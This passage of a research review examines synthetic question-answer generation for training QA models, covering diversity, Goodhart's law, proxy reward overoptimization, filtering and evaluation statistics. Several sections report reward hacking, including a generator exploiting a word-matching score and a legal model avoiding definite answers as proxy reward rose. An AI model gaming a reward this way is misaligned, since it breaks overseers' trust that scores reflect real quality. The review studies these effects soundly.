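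Shakeri and colleagues noticed that beam search produced fewer distinct answers and that its questions were minor variations of one another. Their comparison therefore tests the effect of variety in the answers as well as the questions, which could explain why the gain was larger than on SQuAD. The larger gain may also be partly due to chance. When they kept ten sampled pairs per passage instead of five, without filtering, F1 was only 62.61.

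### Different wording or different facts?

Random sampling leaves it to chance whether a new question covers a new fact or only rewords an old one. In *Explicit over Implict*, Yadav, Kwon and colleagues (2024) instead prompted the generator for a question-answer pair from a particular fifth of the passage, with a particular question word, or about a particular name or other entity. For each method, they trained a QA model on 10,570 pairs and averaged the results of five runs.

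In the table, overlap is the average share of words that two pairs from the same passage have in common. Coverage is the average share of the passage's five parts that contain at least one answer. Both figures are for the BART generator.

| Method | Word overlap (%) | Passage coverage (%) | F1, BART | F1, LLaMa-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.1 | 36.8 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 77.2 | 83.5 |
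| Diverse beam search | 46.9 | 49.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Prompt for a question word | 30.7 | 60.4 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Prompt for a part of the passage | 36.1 | 77.6 | 81.5 | 84.3 |
| Prompt for an entity | 34.6 | 75.9 | 81.8 | 84.2 |

With BART, the two prompts that covered the most of the passage produced the best training data. Prompting for a question word gave the least overlap in wording but a smaller gain. For BART, covering more of the passage therefore seems to matter more than varying the wording. Nucleus sampling added only about half a point, less than Sultan and colleagues found, possibly because this generator also had to select the answers and often took them from the same parts of the passage.

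Variety helped much less with LLaMa-7B, a larger language model from 2023. Its best result, 84.8, was 1.5 points above greedy output and came from a prompt that asked for different question types from different positions. Human-written questions gave 85.2. LLaMa's greedy questions were already far more useful than BART's, which left less room for variety to help.

Asking for variety can also fail badly. Yadav and colleagues repeated the BART test on product, book, film and restaurant reviews, with only about 100 training pairs per subject. On grocery reviews, prompting for a question word gave an EM of 0. Some question words don't suit a passage, but the generator has to write a question anyway. On restaurant reviews, though, prompting for an entity gave an EM of 26.1, compared with 8.2 for human-written pairs. The tests are small, with 136 to 379 questions each.

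Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KCS*, applied nucleus sampling to facts instead of words. To generate questions that need several facts, their system samples a set of sentences from the documents, and a second model writes a question that connects them to the answer. Adding these questions to 5,000 human-written ones improved QA results on HotpotQA and a similar dataset. They warn that choosing sentences arbitrarily brings in irrelevant facts and leads to questions that are too simple or inconsistent with the documents. Removing improbable sentences before sampling reduces that risk.

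A later experiment suggests that paraphrases are much less useful than new questions as training data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), Zhu, Lin and colleagues had a language model write question-answer pairs about long stories. They made seven training sets of the same size by replacing different numbers of these pairs with paraphrases of others. GPT-2 and two Llama 3 models predicted human-written answers better (they had a lower test loss) when their training data contained fewer paraphrases. Human-written data was still better than any of the generated sets.

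The advantage did not hold in every setting. When Zhu and colleagues mixed generated data with human data, moderately varied data helped if human examples were scarce, but highly varied data made the models worse. Varied data also did harm if it differed too much from the human data in other respects.

### When do the errors cost more?

Variety is most likely to help if the generator is good enough that its less probable questions are still correct. Otherwise, the harm from wrong answers can easily outweigh the benefit of variety. When Zhang and Bansal trained only on generated questions, removing those with a low QAP raised EM by 7.4 points, but the gain was at most 1.0 point when they added SQuAD's human-written questions. Human-written questions apparently limit the damage from bad examples, which may be why VQAG's many errors did so little harm.

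A filter can also remove variety. Shakeri and colleagues ranked their sampled pairs by the probability the generator assigned to the answer, and kept the best five per passage. Choosing five from ten gave an F1 of 65.56, but choosing five from twenty gave 63.50, almost as low as beam search. They suspected that the top pairs from a larger sample were too similar. Checking whether an answer is correct avoids this problem in principle, because an unusual question can pass the check as easily as a common one.

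Current language models face the same trade-off. Developers often control variety through temperature, a number t that changes every word's probability before sampling:

$$P_t(w) \propto P(w)^{1/t}$$

A temperature above 1 makes improbable words more likely, and a temperature below 1 makes them less likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) finds that raising the temperature cannot recover valid options without also making improbable mistakes more likely. In a test with random numbers, this trade-off worsened as the sequences grew longer.

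Checking the output can make a higher temperature worthwhile. The *CoT-Factory* system writes the missing reasoning for records of AI agents' actions and rejects reasoning that fails a quality check. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it failed on about a third of the cases even with eight attempts, because every attempt repeated the same mistake. At 0.3 and above, most cases passed. *CoT-Factory* (2026) reports that raising the temperature further improved the model trained on this reasoning by 6.67 points on a set of agent tasks, even though the quality check results barely differed between settings.

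Temperature had less effect on generated programming data in *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (2026). As temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of problems that the trained model solved in one attempt stayed between 15.5% and 17.3%, with no clear trend. The researchers call the results relatively stable, but the share it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 24.6% to 29.3%. The more varied data may have taught the model more ways to approach a problem without making its first attempt more reliable.

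## Why can a score rise while usefulness does not?

A score can rise without usefulness rising for several possible reasons, which call for different remedies. If the score is only loosely related to usefulness, a large rise in the score brings a small gain. If a generator produces questions that score well because of a flaw in the score, usefulness can fall. Even if the score is sound, the QA model may have little left to learn from better questions.

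Goodhart's law covers the cases where the problem lies in the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control. In question generation, the pattern is that high-scoring questions tend to be good ones. Developers use it for control when they train on the score, filter by it or use it to choose among candidates.

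### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest explanation. A score reflects both quality and error, so the highest scores tend to include errors in the question's favor. Zhang and Bansal give two paraphrases of a question about a master of arts that ask for the same fact, but one has a QAP of 34 and the other 18. A program that keeps the first one raises QAP by 16 points with almost no improvement in quality.

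In extremal Goodhart, very high scores come from unusual questions, for which the ordinary relationship between score and quality no longer holds. When a QA model can answer a human-written question confidently, the question usually makes sense. But Hosking and Riedel's generator produced "who in anglicans ?", which points to the answer but isn't a meaningful question. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases.

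Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer raises the score by changing something that doesn't make questions good. Good questions often share words with the human reference because they ask for the same fact. Inserting the reference's words into a text raises the overlap without changing the text's quality. This is how GPT-3.5's statements outscored valid human questions in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

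Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. For example, a company that sells generated questions might know that its customer discards those with a low QAP. It could get bad questions past this filter by adding words copied from next to each answer. Whether a reward-trained generator counts as such a party depends on the definition. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where an incentive changes an agent's goal, which describes reward training fairly well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reserve the term for a model that actively manipulates its reward. They thought their own models were too weak to do that and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

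### What an imperfect correlation predicts

Let S be a question's score and U its usefulness, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation r, so that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud around a straight line. Then

$$U = rS + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is an error that averages zero and is independent of S. Among questions with a score of s, the error averages out, leaving

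$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid S = s] = rs$$

If a developer selects questions that score one standard deviation higher on average, the questions' expected usefulness rises by r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between score and usefulness. Hosking and Riedel found a correlation of 0.439 between the QA score and human ratings of relevance. If relevance stands in for usefulness, the expected gain is 0.44 standard deviations.

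Training with the QA and fluency rewards together raised the QA model's F1 by only 2.0 points. F1 on a single question is often either 0 or 100, so its standard deviation might be around 40 points. The rise would then be 0.05 standard deviations, and the predicted gain in relevance would be 0.439 × 0.05, or about 0.02. Nobody would notice a gain that small in ratings of 300 questions.

But the relevance rating fell. If the correlation is positive, this model never predicts a fall, however strongly the developer selects, because the line slopes upward everywhere. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a reward that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. An imperfect correlation can explain a smaller gain than expected, but something else must have made these questions worse.

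One possible explanation is that reward training may damage the generator in ways that have little to do with the score. The formula describes choosing among questions that a generator already writes, but reward training changes the generator. Hosking and Riedel suspected that training with their adversarial discriminator had mostly added noise to the generator's predictions.

The generator may also have learned to exploit the score, as the paper's examples suggest. For the passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the generator trained on both rewards asked "who are the writings of the church 's founders?" The question makes no sense, but it consists almost entirely of words from the passage, so a QA model that relies on word matching might answer it correctly. One example can't show how often this happened.

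### How a well-correlated score can favor the worst question

A correlation describes a generator's usual output, while optimization concentrates on whatever scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example for AI output in general. Applied to questions, it looks like this:

| Question | Probability of writing it | True quality | Score |
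|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Fragment | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The generator rarely writes the fragment, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, twice the figure that Hosking and Riedel found. If a program generates several questions and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises from 0.74 with one question to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.58 with fifty. At first, selection mostly replaces mediocre questions with good ones. With more candidates, the fragment is more likely to be among them, and it gets the highest score whenever it appears.

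The distribution of the errors also matters. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but if huge errors are common enough, score and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. QAP cannot exceed 1, so it has no huge errors. However, the fragment shows that a bounded score can also fail if its errors favor bad questions.

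Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the effect before anyone optimizes. They measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K, which is 0 if the probabilities of the outputs have not changed and grows as they move away from the original ones:

$$K = \sum_q p_{\text{new}}(q) \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(q)}{p_{\text{old}}(q)}$$

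For small K, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

A is √2 times the correlation times the standard deviation of quality. B describes how the relationship curves as selection moves toward the top scores. In the jointly normal case, B is 0 and raising the score by one standard deviation gives K = 1/2, so the gain is again r standard deviations. Two scores with the same correlation can have different values of B, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off.

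In tests on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, including B reduced the forecast error by 6% to 34%. Choi and colleagues tested only gentle optimization, up to K = 0.10. Choosing the better of two random candidates usually exceeds that limit, so their forecast hasn't yet been tested at the strength of selection that question-generation developers typically use.

A simpler check is to look at which questions score highest. For the relevance reward that Xie and colleagues tested, the median and maximum reward rose with the human rating, so the worst questions did not reach the top scores. It was also the reward that improved all their human ratings.

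### A filter that helped and then hurt

Zhang and Bansal's filter offers a closer look at usefulness itself, because they trained a QA model at each setting. They removed generated questions whose QAP fell below a cutoff, and tried five cutoffs:

| QAP cutoff | Generated questions kept | EM | F1 | EM with SQuAD's questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 54.55 | 67.91 | 72.97 |
| 0.2 | 84,000 | 61.18 | 71.65 | 73.88 |
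| 0.4 | 69,000 | 61.97 | 72.48 | 73.47 |
| 0.6 | 55,000 | 60.38 | 70.51 | 73.96 |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 57.47 | 66.48 | 73.65 |

When the training data consists only of generated questions, the pattern looks like over-optimization. The average QAP rises with every stricter cutoff, but EM improves only up to a cutoff of 0.4 and then drops by 4.5 points, or roughly 240 test questions. At a cutoff of 0.8, F1 is lower than with no filter.

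However, each stricter cutoff also leaves fewer questions, and a QA model usually learns less from 40,000 examples than from 69,000. The drop could occur because the high-scoring questions are less useful, because there are fewer of them, or both. Adding SQuAD's 87,000 human questions removes the clear drop, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the human questions could make up for lost quantity or for whatever the high-scoring questions lack.

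The missing control is to train on the same number of questions at every cutoff. The simpler version draws 40,000 at random from each of the five sets. If the 0.8 set still trains a worse model than the 0.4 set, its questions are less useful. If the difference disappears, it was caused by having less training data. A better version would generate enough questions to leave 120,000 after each cutoff. A third passed the 0.8 cutoff, so this would take about 360,000 answers, and Du and Cardie's collection has more than enough.

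In Zhang and Bansal's other results, tripling the amount of unfiltered data raised EM from 55.06 to 57.14 with their ordinary generator and from 55.89 to 57.05 with the rewarded one. If EM changes by the same amount whenever the data changes by the same factor, shrinking the set from 69,000 to 40,000 questions should lower EM by about one point, far less than the 4.5-point drop. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a small, clean set behaves like a large, unfiltered one, but size alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A strict cutoff keeps questions that an existing QA model already answers well, so it may remove difficulty and variety along with the wrong answers.

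Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested filters on web text while controlling for the amount of training data. A classifier scored documents by their resemblance to a collection of supposedly high-quality pages. Gao made every training set 40 GB, whether the filter had discarded 41% of the documents or 93%, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on each. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Stricter filtering can therefore lower accuracy even when the amount of training data stays the same.

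Gao called this regressional Goodhart, but Gao and colleagues later proved that regressional effects alone need not cause a decline. A second experiment in the 2021 paper suggests a better explanation. Once the filter had discarded about 60% of the documents, the share resembling books began to drop sharply. The classifier was selecting one style of writing, so stricter filtering removed other kinds of good text.

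Losing data can also do harm by itself. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a pool of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered pool if they trained for long enough, but filtering helped the smallest model.

This is weak support for leaving generated questions unfiltered. Much of the bad text on the web is irrelevant or garbled, and large models can learn to distinguish it from good text. Mohri and colleagues note that false text that looks just like good text could still be harmful, and a fluent question paired with the wrong answer fits that description. Zhang and Bansal's QA model improved so much at the 0.4 cutoff that many of the discarded questions had evidently been harming it.

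### Over-optimization curves

The classic measurements of a quality that rises and then falls come from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments on instruction-following language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices of the better response in each pair. They then optimized a language model's responses for the proxy's reward and tracked the gold reward.

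They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d as the square root of K, the gold reward R followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-n, α sets how fast the gain initially rises and β sets how strongly it declines. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Replacing d with √K gives α√K − βK, the same form as Choi and colleagues' forecast with a negative B. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before doing harm. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

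*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the measurements with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how the peak depends on the proxy's training data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, though log M without the square root did almost as well (0.990). The reward grows slowly under either fit. For example, multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

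A gold model can also be wrong, so results with known correct answers are a useful check. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n selection considered more answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning, and its accuracy declined early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. The model increasingly avoided giving a definite answer.

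An imperfect score does not always produce this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

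Most reward experiments in question generation compare a generator only before and after training, so their results don't show whether the reward never helped or helped until training went too far. To find out, a developer could save the generator at intervals and train a QA model on questions from each version.

### Has the QA model run out of things to learn?

Usefulness can also level off without any Goodhart effect. If a QA model has already learned most of what it could from better questions, improving the questions will barely change its EM.

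Zhang and Bansal found that adding more filtered questions to SQuAD eventually stopped raising exact match (EM). EM was 72.52 with SQuAD alone and 73.96 with questions from a tenth of Du and Cardie's collection. It reached 74.64 with eight tenths of the collection and fell to 74.27 with all of it. They conjectured that the quality of the questions, rather than their number, set the limit, and called for more varied and difficult ones.

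If saturation is the explanation, the advantage of better questions should shrink as the QA model gets more data. In Zhang and Bansal's comparison without SQuAD, the rewarded generator's advantage in EM did shrink as the data doubled and tripled. But its advantage in F1 disappeared and then returned larger than before, and chance could account for both results.

Saturation is also unlikely to explain why the average gain was only 0.4. The best of those QA models reached an EM of about 57, nearly 15 points below the 71.92 that training on SQuAD's human questions gave on the same test. Better questions could have closed only part of that gap, because some of it came from differences in the passages and in how people and software choose answers.

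A score is more plausibly able to rise without a rise in usefulness when the QA model is stronger. In the experiment by Sultan and colleagues, even a perfect imitation of the human questions would have raised F1 by less than two points over questions generated with beam search. Zhang and Bansal's generated questions added 1.69 points of EM to their original QA model but at most 1.19 to a stronger one based on BERT. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' small QA model kept improving until generated questions made up half of its training data.

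Saturation cannot explain a fall, such as the 4.5-point drop in EM with the strict QAP filter or the lower ratings that people gave Hosking and Riedel's questions. When results are flat, a developer can test for saturation by training new QA models on much smaller samples, perhaps 5,000 questions from each generator, and repeating the runs. If the higher-scoring questions produce clearly better models with 5,000 questions but not with 120,000, saturation is the likely cause. If they do no better with 5,000, the problem is more likely the score.

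## How far can training a question-answering model be trusted as a test?

A QA-based evaluation can rank the wrong generator first, because the number of questions, the choice of QA model, the test set and chance can each change which generator scores higher. A lead of half a point in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a generator is better, and a much larger lead may only mean that it supplied more questions.

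### More questions or better ones?

The 2023 experiment by Ushio and colleagues, in which generated pairs narrowly beat human-written ones, compared three ways of producing question-answer pairs. A pipeline uses one model to pick an answer from each sentence and another to write the question. A multitask system trains a single model to do both. An end-to-end system reads a paragraph and writes all its pairs at once. Every system was trained on SQuAD. The QA model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained and tested separately on each of the four kinds of text.

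The table gives DistilBERT's F1 with human-written pairs and with the two best systems. The figures in brackets are the number of generated pairs per human-written pair.

| Text | Human pairs | BART-large, multitask | T5-large, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 45.9 | 53.6 (4.6) | 49.1 (2.1) |
| Wikipedia | 55.6 | 54.1 (2.4) | 56.1 (2.1) |
| New York Times | 61.4 | 57.7 (3.1) | 60.7 (2.1) |
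| Reddit | 50.1 | 51.6 (4.7) | 48.8 (2.0) |
| Average | 53.3 | 54.3 (3.7) | 53.7 (2.1) |

BART's pairs beat the human ones only on Amazon and Reddit, where they outnumbered the human pairs by the most. Ushio and colleagues write that BART and T5 also beat the human pairs on average EM, but their own figures are 36.7 for BART and 37.3 for both T5 and the human pairs.

For the equal-sized comparison, Ushio and colleagues cut the sets at random ten times and averaged the results. No generator beat the human pairs, but T5 moved ahead of BART, which had lost nearly three quarters of its pairs while T5 had lost about half. The researchers conclude that T5's pairs are of higher quality. Their chart's caption names BART's pipeline system instead of the multitask one, so it is not entirely clear which BART system T5 overtook. The full sets matter to a developer who can easily generate more pairs,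 but only the equal-sized sets show which system's pairs are better.

Ushio and colleagues also had five generators write questions for the human-chosen answers, so the passages, answers and number of pairs stayed the same. QA models trained on the generated questions had F1 scores between 48.5 and 50.7, compared with 53.3 for the human questions. T5-base ranked first and T5-large fourth. In Ushio and colleagues' 2022 experiment, generators fine-tuned with the same settings ranked in the order of their BLEU scores, with T5-large first. The later test used a different QA model, different text and about 3,000 questions instead of a million. Neither ranking is based on repeated runs, so chance may also have affected the results.

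### The QA model, the filter and the answers

*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* shows how much other choices matter. The researchers trained their generators on half of SQuAD's training articles and generated new questions from the other half, averaging each result over five random splits. They put some of the generated sets through a round-trip filter, which has a QA model answer each question and discards the question-answer pair if the model's answer differs from the intended one.

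The table shows the EM of two QA models of similar size, BERT-Large and the researchers' own BERT-345M. BERT-345M had better pretraining, which is the general language training that comes before question answering.

| Training data | Pairs | BERT-345M | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, no filter | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Human answers, filter | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Human answers, two questions each, filter | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
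| Generated answers, no filter | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Generated answers, filter | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Human questions and answers | 42,472 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

With human answers, the filter raised EM by 0.6 points for BERT-345M and lowered it by 2.5 for BERT-Large. The researchers think BERT-Large needs more training data, so losing 18,000 pairs hurt its performance more. Someone who tested only BERT-Large could have concluded that the filter was removing good questions.

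The source of the answers matters even more. Without a filter, BERT-345M scored 4.3 points lower when trained with generated answers than with human ones, although the generated set had over five times as many pairs. With only names and similar entities as answers, EM fell to 59.3, because about half of SQuAD's answers are of other kinds. A test that supplies human answers therefore skips a step where a real system can lose much of its quality, and its results are not comparable with those of a test that uses generated answers.

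A QA model's training settings can also change the ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a web-text dataset, one with more of the duplicates removed. The version with more duplicates did better at one learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. They recommend tuning the settings for each dataset, or using a very low learning rate when tuning would take too much compute. Their experiments were on pretraining, but fine-tuning a QA model also requires choosing these settings. Ushio and colleagues used default settings for the QA model in 2022 and searched for good ones in 2023.

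Zhang and Bansal's filter made less difference when human-written questions were added to the training data, and generated questions can add no measurable benefit to human-written ones. In *Asking Questions the Human Way* (2020), a model trained only on a generated set the size of SQuAD reached an EM of 74.47, but adding that set to SQuAD brought no improvement over SQuAD alone. The researchers suggest that a model trained on SQuAD could already answer most of the generated questions.

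Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, measure these two kinds of usefulness separately. What they call quality is the score from training on generated data alone, divided by the score from real data. Their measure of utility compares the benefit of adding generated data with the benefit of adding the same amount of new real data:

$$U = \frac{a_{\text{real+generated}} - a_{\text{real}}}{a_{\text{real+more real}} - a_{\text{real}}}$$

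Here, a is a model's score after training on the named data. In an invented example, a QA model scores 70 with its original human questions, 74 with twice as many human questions, and 71 with generated questions added instead, so U is 0.25. Copies of the original questions would have high quality but almost no utility. In controlled classification experiments, Simionescu and Costa found that a larger share of copies made the generated data look more like real data but reduced the gain from adding it.

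### What does an EM of 88.4 leave untested?

The best-known result in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* is an EM of 88.4 on SQuAD's development set, from a model trained on 17.4 million generated questions about generated text. Training on SQuAD's 87,599 human-written questions gave 87.7. The improvement amounts to about 74 development-set questions and required roughly 200 times as much data. When both training sets had the same number of questions and used human-chosen answers, questions from the largest generator gave 84.9 and human-written questions gave 86.3.

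The models that chose the answers, wrote the questions and filtered them were all trained on SQuAD's human-written questions, though the researchers describe the result as needing no human supervision, only other models. The experiment shows that a generator can turn 87,599 human questions into a larger and slightly more useful training set, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without the human questions.

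Filtering the generated questions with a QA model trained on SQuAD also makes the test partly circular. Suppose the filter has learned from SQuAD to answer any "when" question with the date nearest to the words it shares with the passage. It will keep the generated questions for which this shortcut works and discard many of the others. A new QA model can then learn the same shortcut from those questions. The shortcut will also work on many of SQuAD's test questions, because crowdworkers wrote them in the same way as the questions that trained the filter. EM could therefore rise even if the new model were no better at understanding a passage.

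A reward such as QAP creates the same problem if the QA model that calculates it was trained on the dataset used in the test. The researchers removed the test articles from the generator's source text, which prevents memorization but not circularity. The score still has some value because people wrote the test questions, and a generator whose questions passed the filter but made no sense to people would probably produce a poor QA model. Testing on a dataset that was not used to train the generator or the filter would show how much of the gain is real.

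Testing a QA model on other datasets matters more as the training set grows. *Practical Annotation Strategies for Question Answering Datasets* (2020) measured how much training data a QA model needs to come within 0.5% of its final performance. Models trained on SQuAD or either of two similar datasets needed 85% to 90% of the training data to reach that level on the dataset's own test, but only about 30% to reach it on other datasets. Adding more SQuAD-like questions can therefore keep raising the SQuAD score after scores on other datasets have stopped improving.

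There is also evidence in favor of the SQuAD test. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created the four test sets that Ushio and colleagues later used, and tested over 100 SQuAD models on them. The models' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on the new sets well, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, although average F1 was 3.8 points lower on news, 14.0 lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on Amazon reviews. Human F1 fell by at most 3.0 points.

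This supports using SQuAD to tell good models from bad ones. It gives weaker support for using SQuAD to compare two generators, because those models varied widely in ability and a strong overall trend can hide many reversals among close scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the usual test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on one simple kind of unfamiliar sentence ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

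### How chance can hide half a point

McCoy and colleagues' runs differed only in their seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. A seed can affect the order of the training examples and the starting values of some parameters. In an invented example, a QA model trained on generator B's questions has an EM half a point higher on average than one trained on generator A's, but each model's EM has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, which is larger than the average difference between the models.

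| Run | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Average | 70.0 | 70.5 |

A researcher who stopped after the first run would choose A. If the researcher took one result at random from each column, A would win 6 times out of 25. Even with all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage is about −0.4 to 1.4, so the experiment can't rule out that A is as good or better. The number of runs needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level is

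$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5, this gives 31 runs for each generator. A gain of 0.4, the average in Zhang and Bansal's comparison, would need 48.

The 0.6 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with five seeds per task and reports a variance in accuracy of 0.24 on one reading test and 12.21 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.5 and 3.5 points. In *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, Crane (2018) trained a model to find sentences that answer a question, using 200 different seeds. The results varied by more than most of the improvements published on the same two datasets.

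In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing ways of training language models to reason in Greek before they repeated one run with new seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect of data or training method they had measured was smaller than that range.

The choice of test questions adds a separate error, which more training runs cannot reduce. SQuAD's development questions come from only 48 articles, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question and grouping the questions by passage. If d is the difference between the two models' scores on a question, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is

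$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{passages}} \left(\sum_{\text{questions}} (d - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

Miller found that grouping made the standard error of a single model's score 3.05 times as large on one reading test but only 1.10 times as large on another. The earlier half-point estimate for Zhang and Bansal's comparison is probably too small because it treats every question as independent.

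### Useful to whom?

Even a precise result measures only how useful the questions are to a QA model, which can learn from questions that wouldn't help a person. When Shinoda and colleagues had people judge their varied questions, nearly 25% were not understandable or meaningful, and many had wrong answers, yet QA models still benefited from them. A student given the same questions would waste time on the meaningless ones and might learn something false from those with wrong answers. EM also doesn't show whether a question is at the right level for a class or asks about anything worth knowing. Measuring that requires trying the questions on students, or at least on simulated ones.

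Search has different requirements. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the passage, but people using a search engine usually haven't seen the page that contains the answer. Training on questions that share many words with their passage may help a model find a phrase in that passage but do little to help it find the right page among millions.

### A fairer comparison

Most of these faults are avoidable, which is a good reason to improve the test instead of going back to BLEU. A sound comparison of question generators would follow these steps:

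1. Give every generator the same passages and train on the same number of pairs from each. Supply the answers if only the question writing is of interest. Include an equal number of human-written pairs, and report results for the full generated sets separately.
2. Choose the QA model's learning rate separately for each set, using human-written questions that are not in the test.
3. Train at least five times on each set with different seeds and report every run. Each generator needs the same number of attempts, because the best of many runs can score well above a typical one, as *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found.
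4. Repeat the comparison with at least two QA models that had different pretraining.
5. Test on human-written questions from several sources, including one that no generator, reward or filter has learned from.
6. Report the difference between generators with a confidence interval that allows for both seeds and shared passages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models.

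Training one QA model with extra seeds does not replace the fourth step. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned 43 models ten times each. The models differed only in their pretraining seed, which accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well they generalized after fine-tuning.

For two generators and a human-written set, five seeds and two QA models make 30 training runs, plus the search for learning rates. That is practical with a model as small as DistilBERT, and additional test sets need no more training. Detecting large differences takes fewer runs. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compared ways of selecting training documents, with three seeds each. One method beat random selection by 4.59 points on a test where the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.27. In a second comparison, some methods with close scores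 changed rank when the researchers repeated the runs. Distinguishing the two generators in the invented example would take 62 runs, and a developer might sensibly choose the cheaper one instead.

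## Do quality scores predict the value of data written by current language models?

Most developers lack the computing power to train a model on every candidate dataset, so they usually have one language model write more examples than they need, have a second model grade them, and train on those with the best grades. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, the grades were often poor predictors of how much a model learned from the examples. Scores that compare generated data with real examples of the task predicted this better on some tasks but failed on others.

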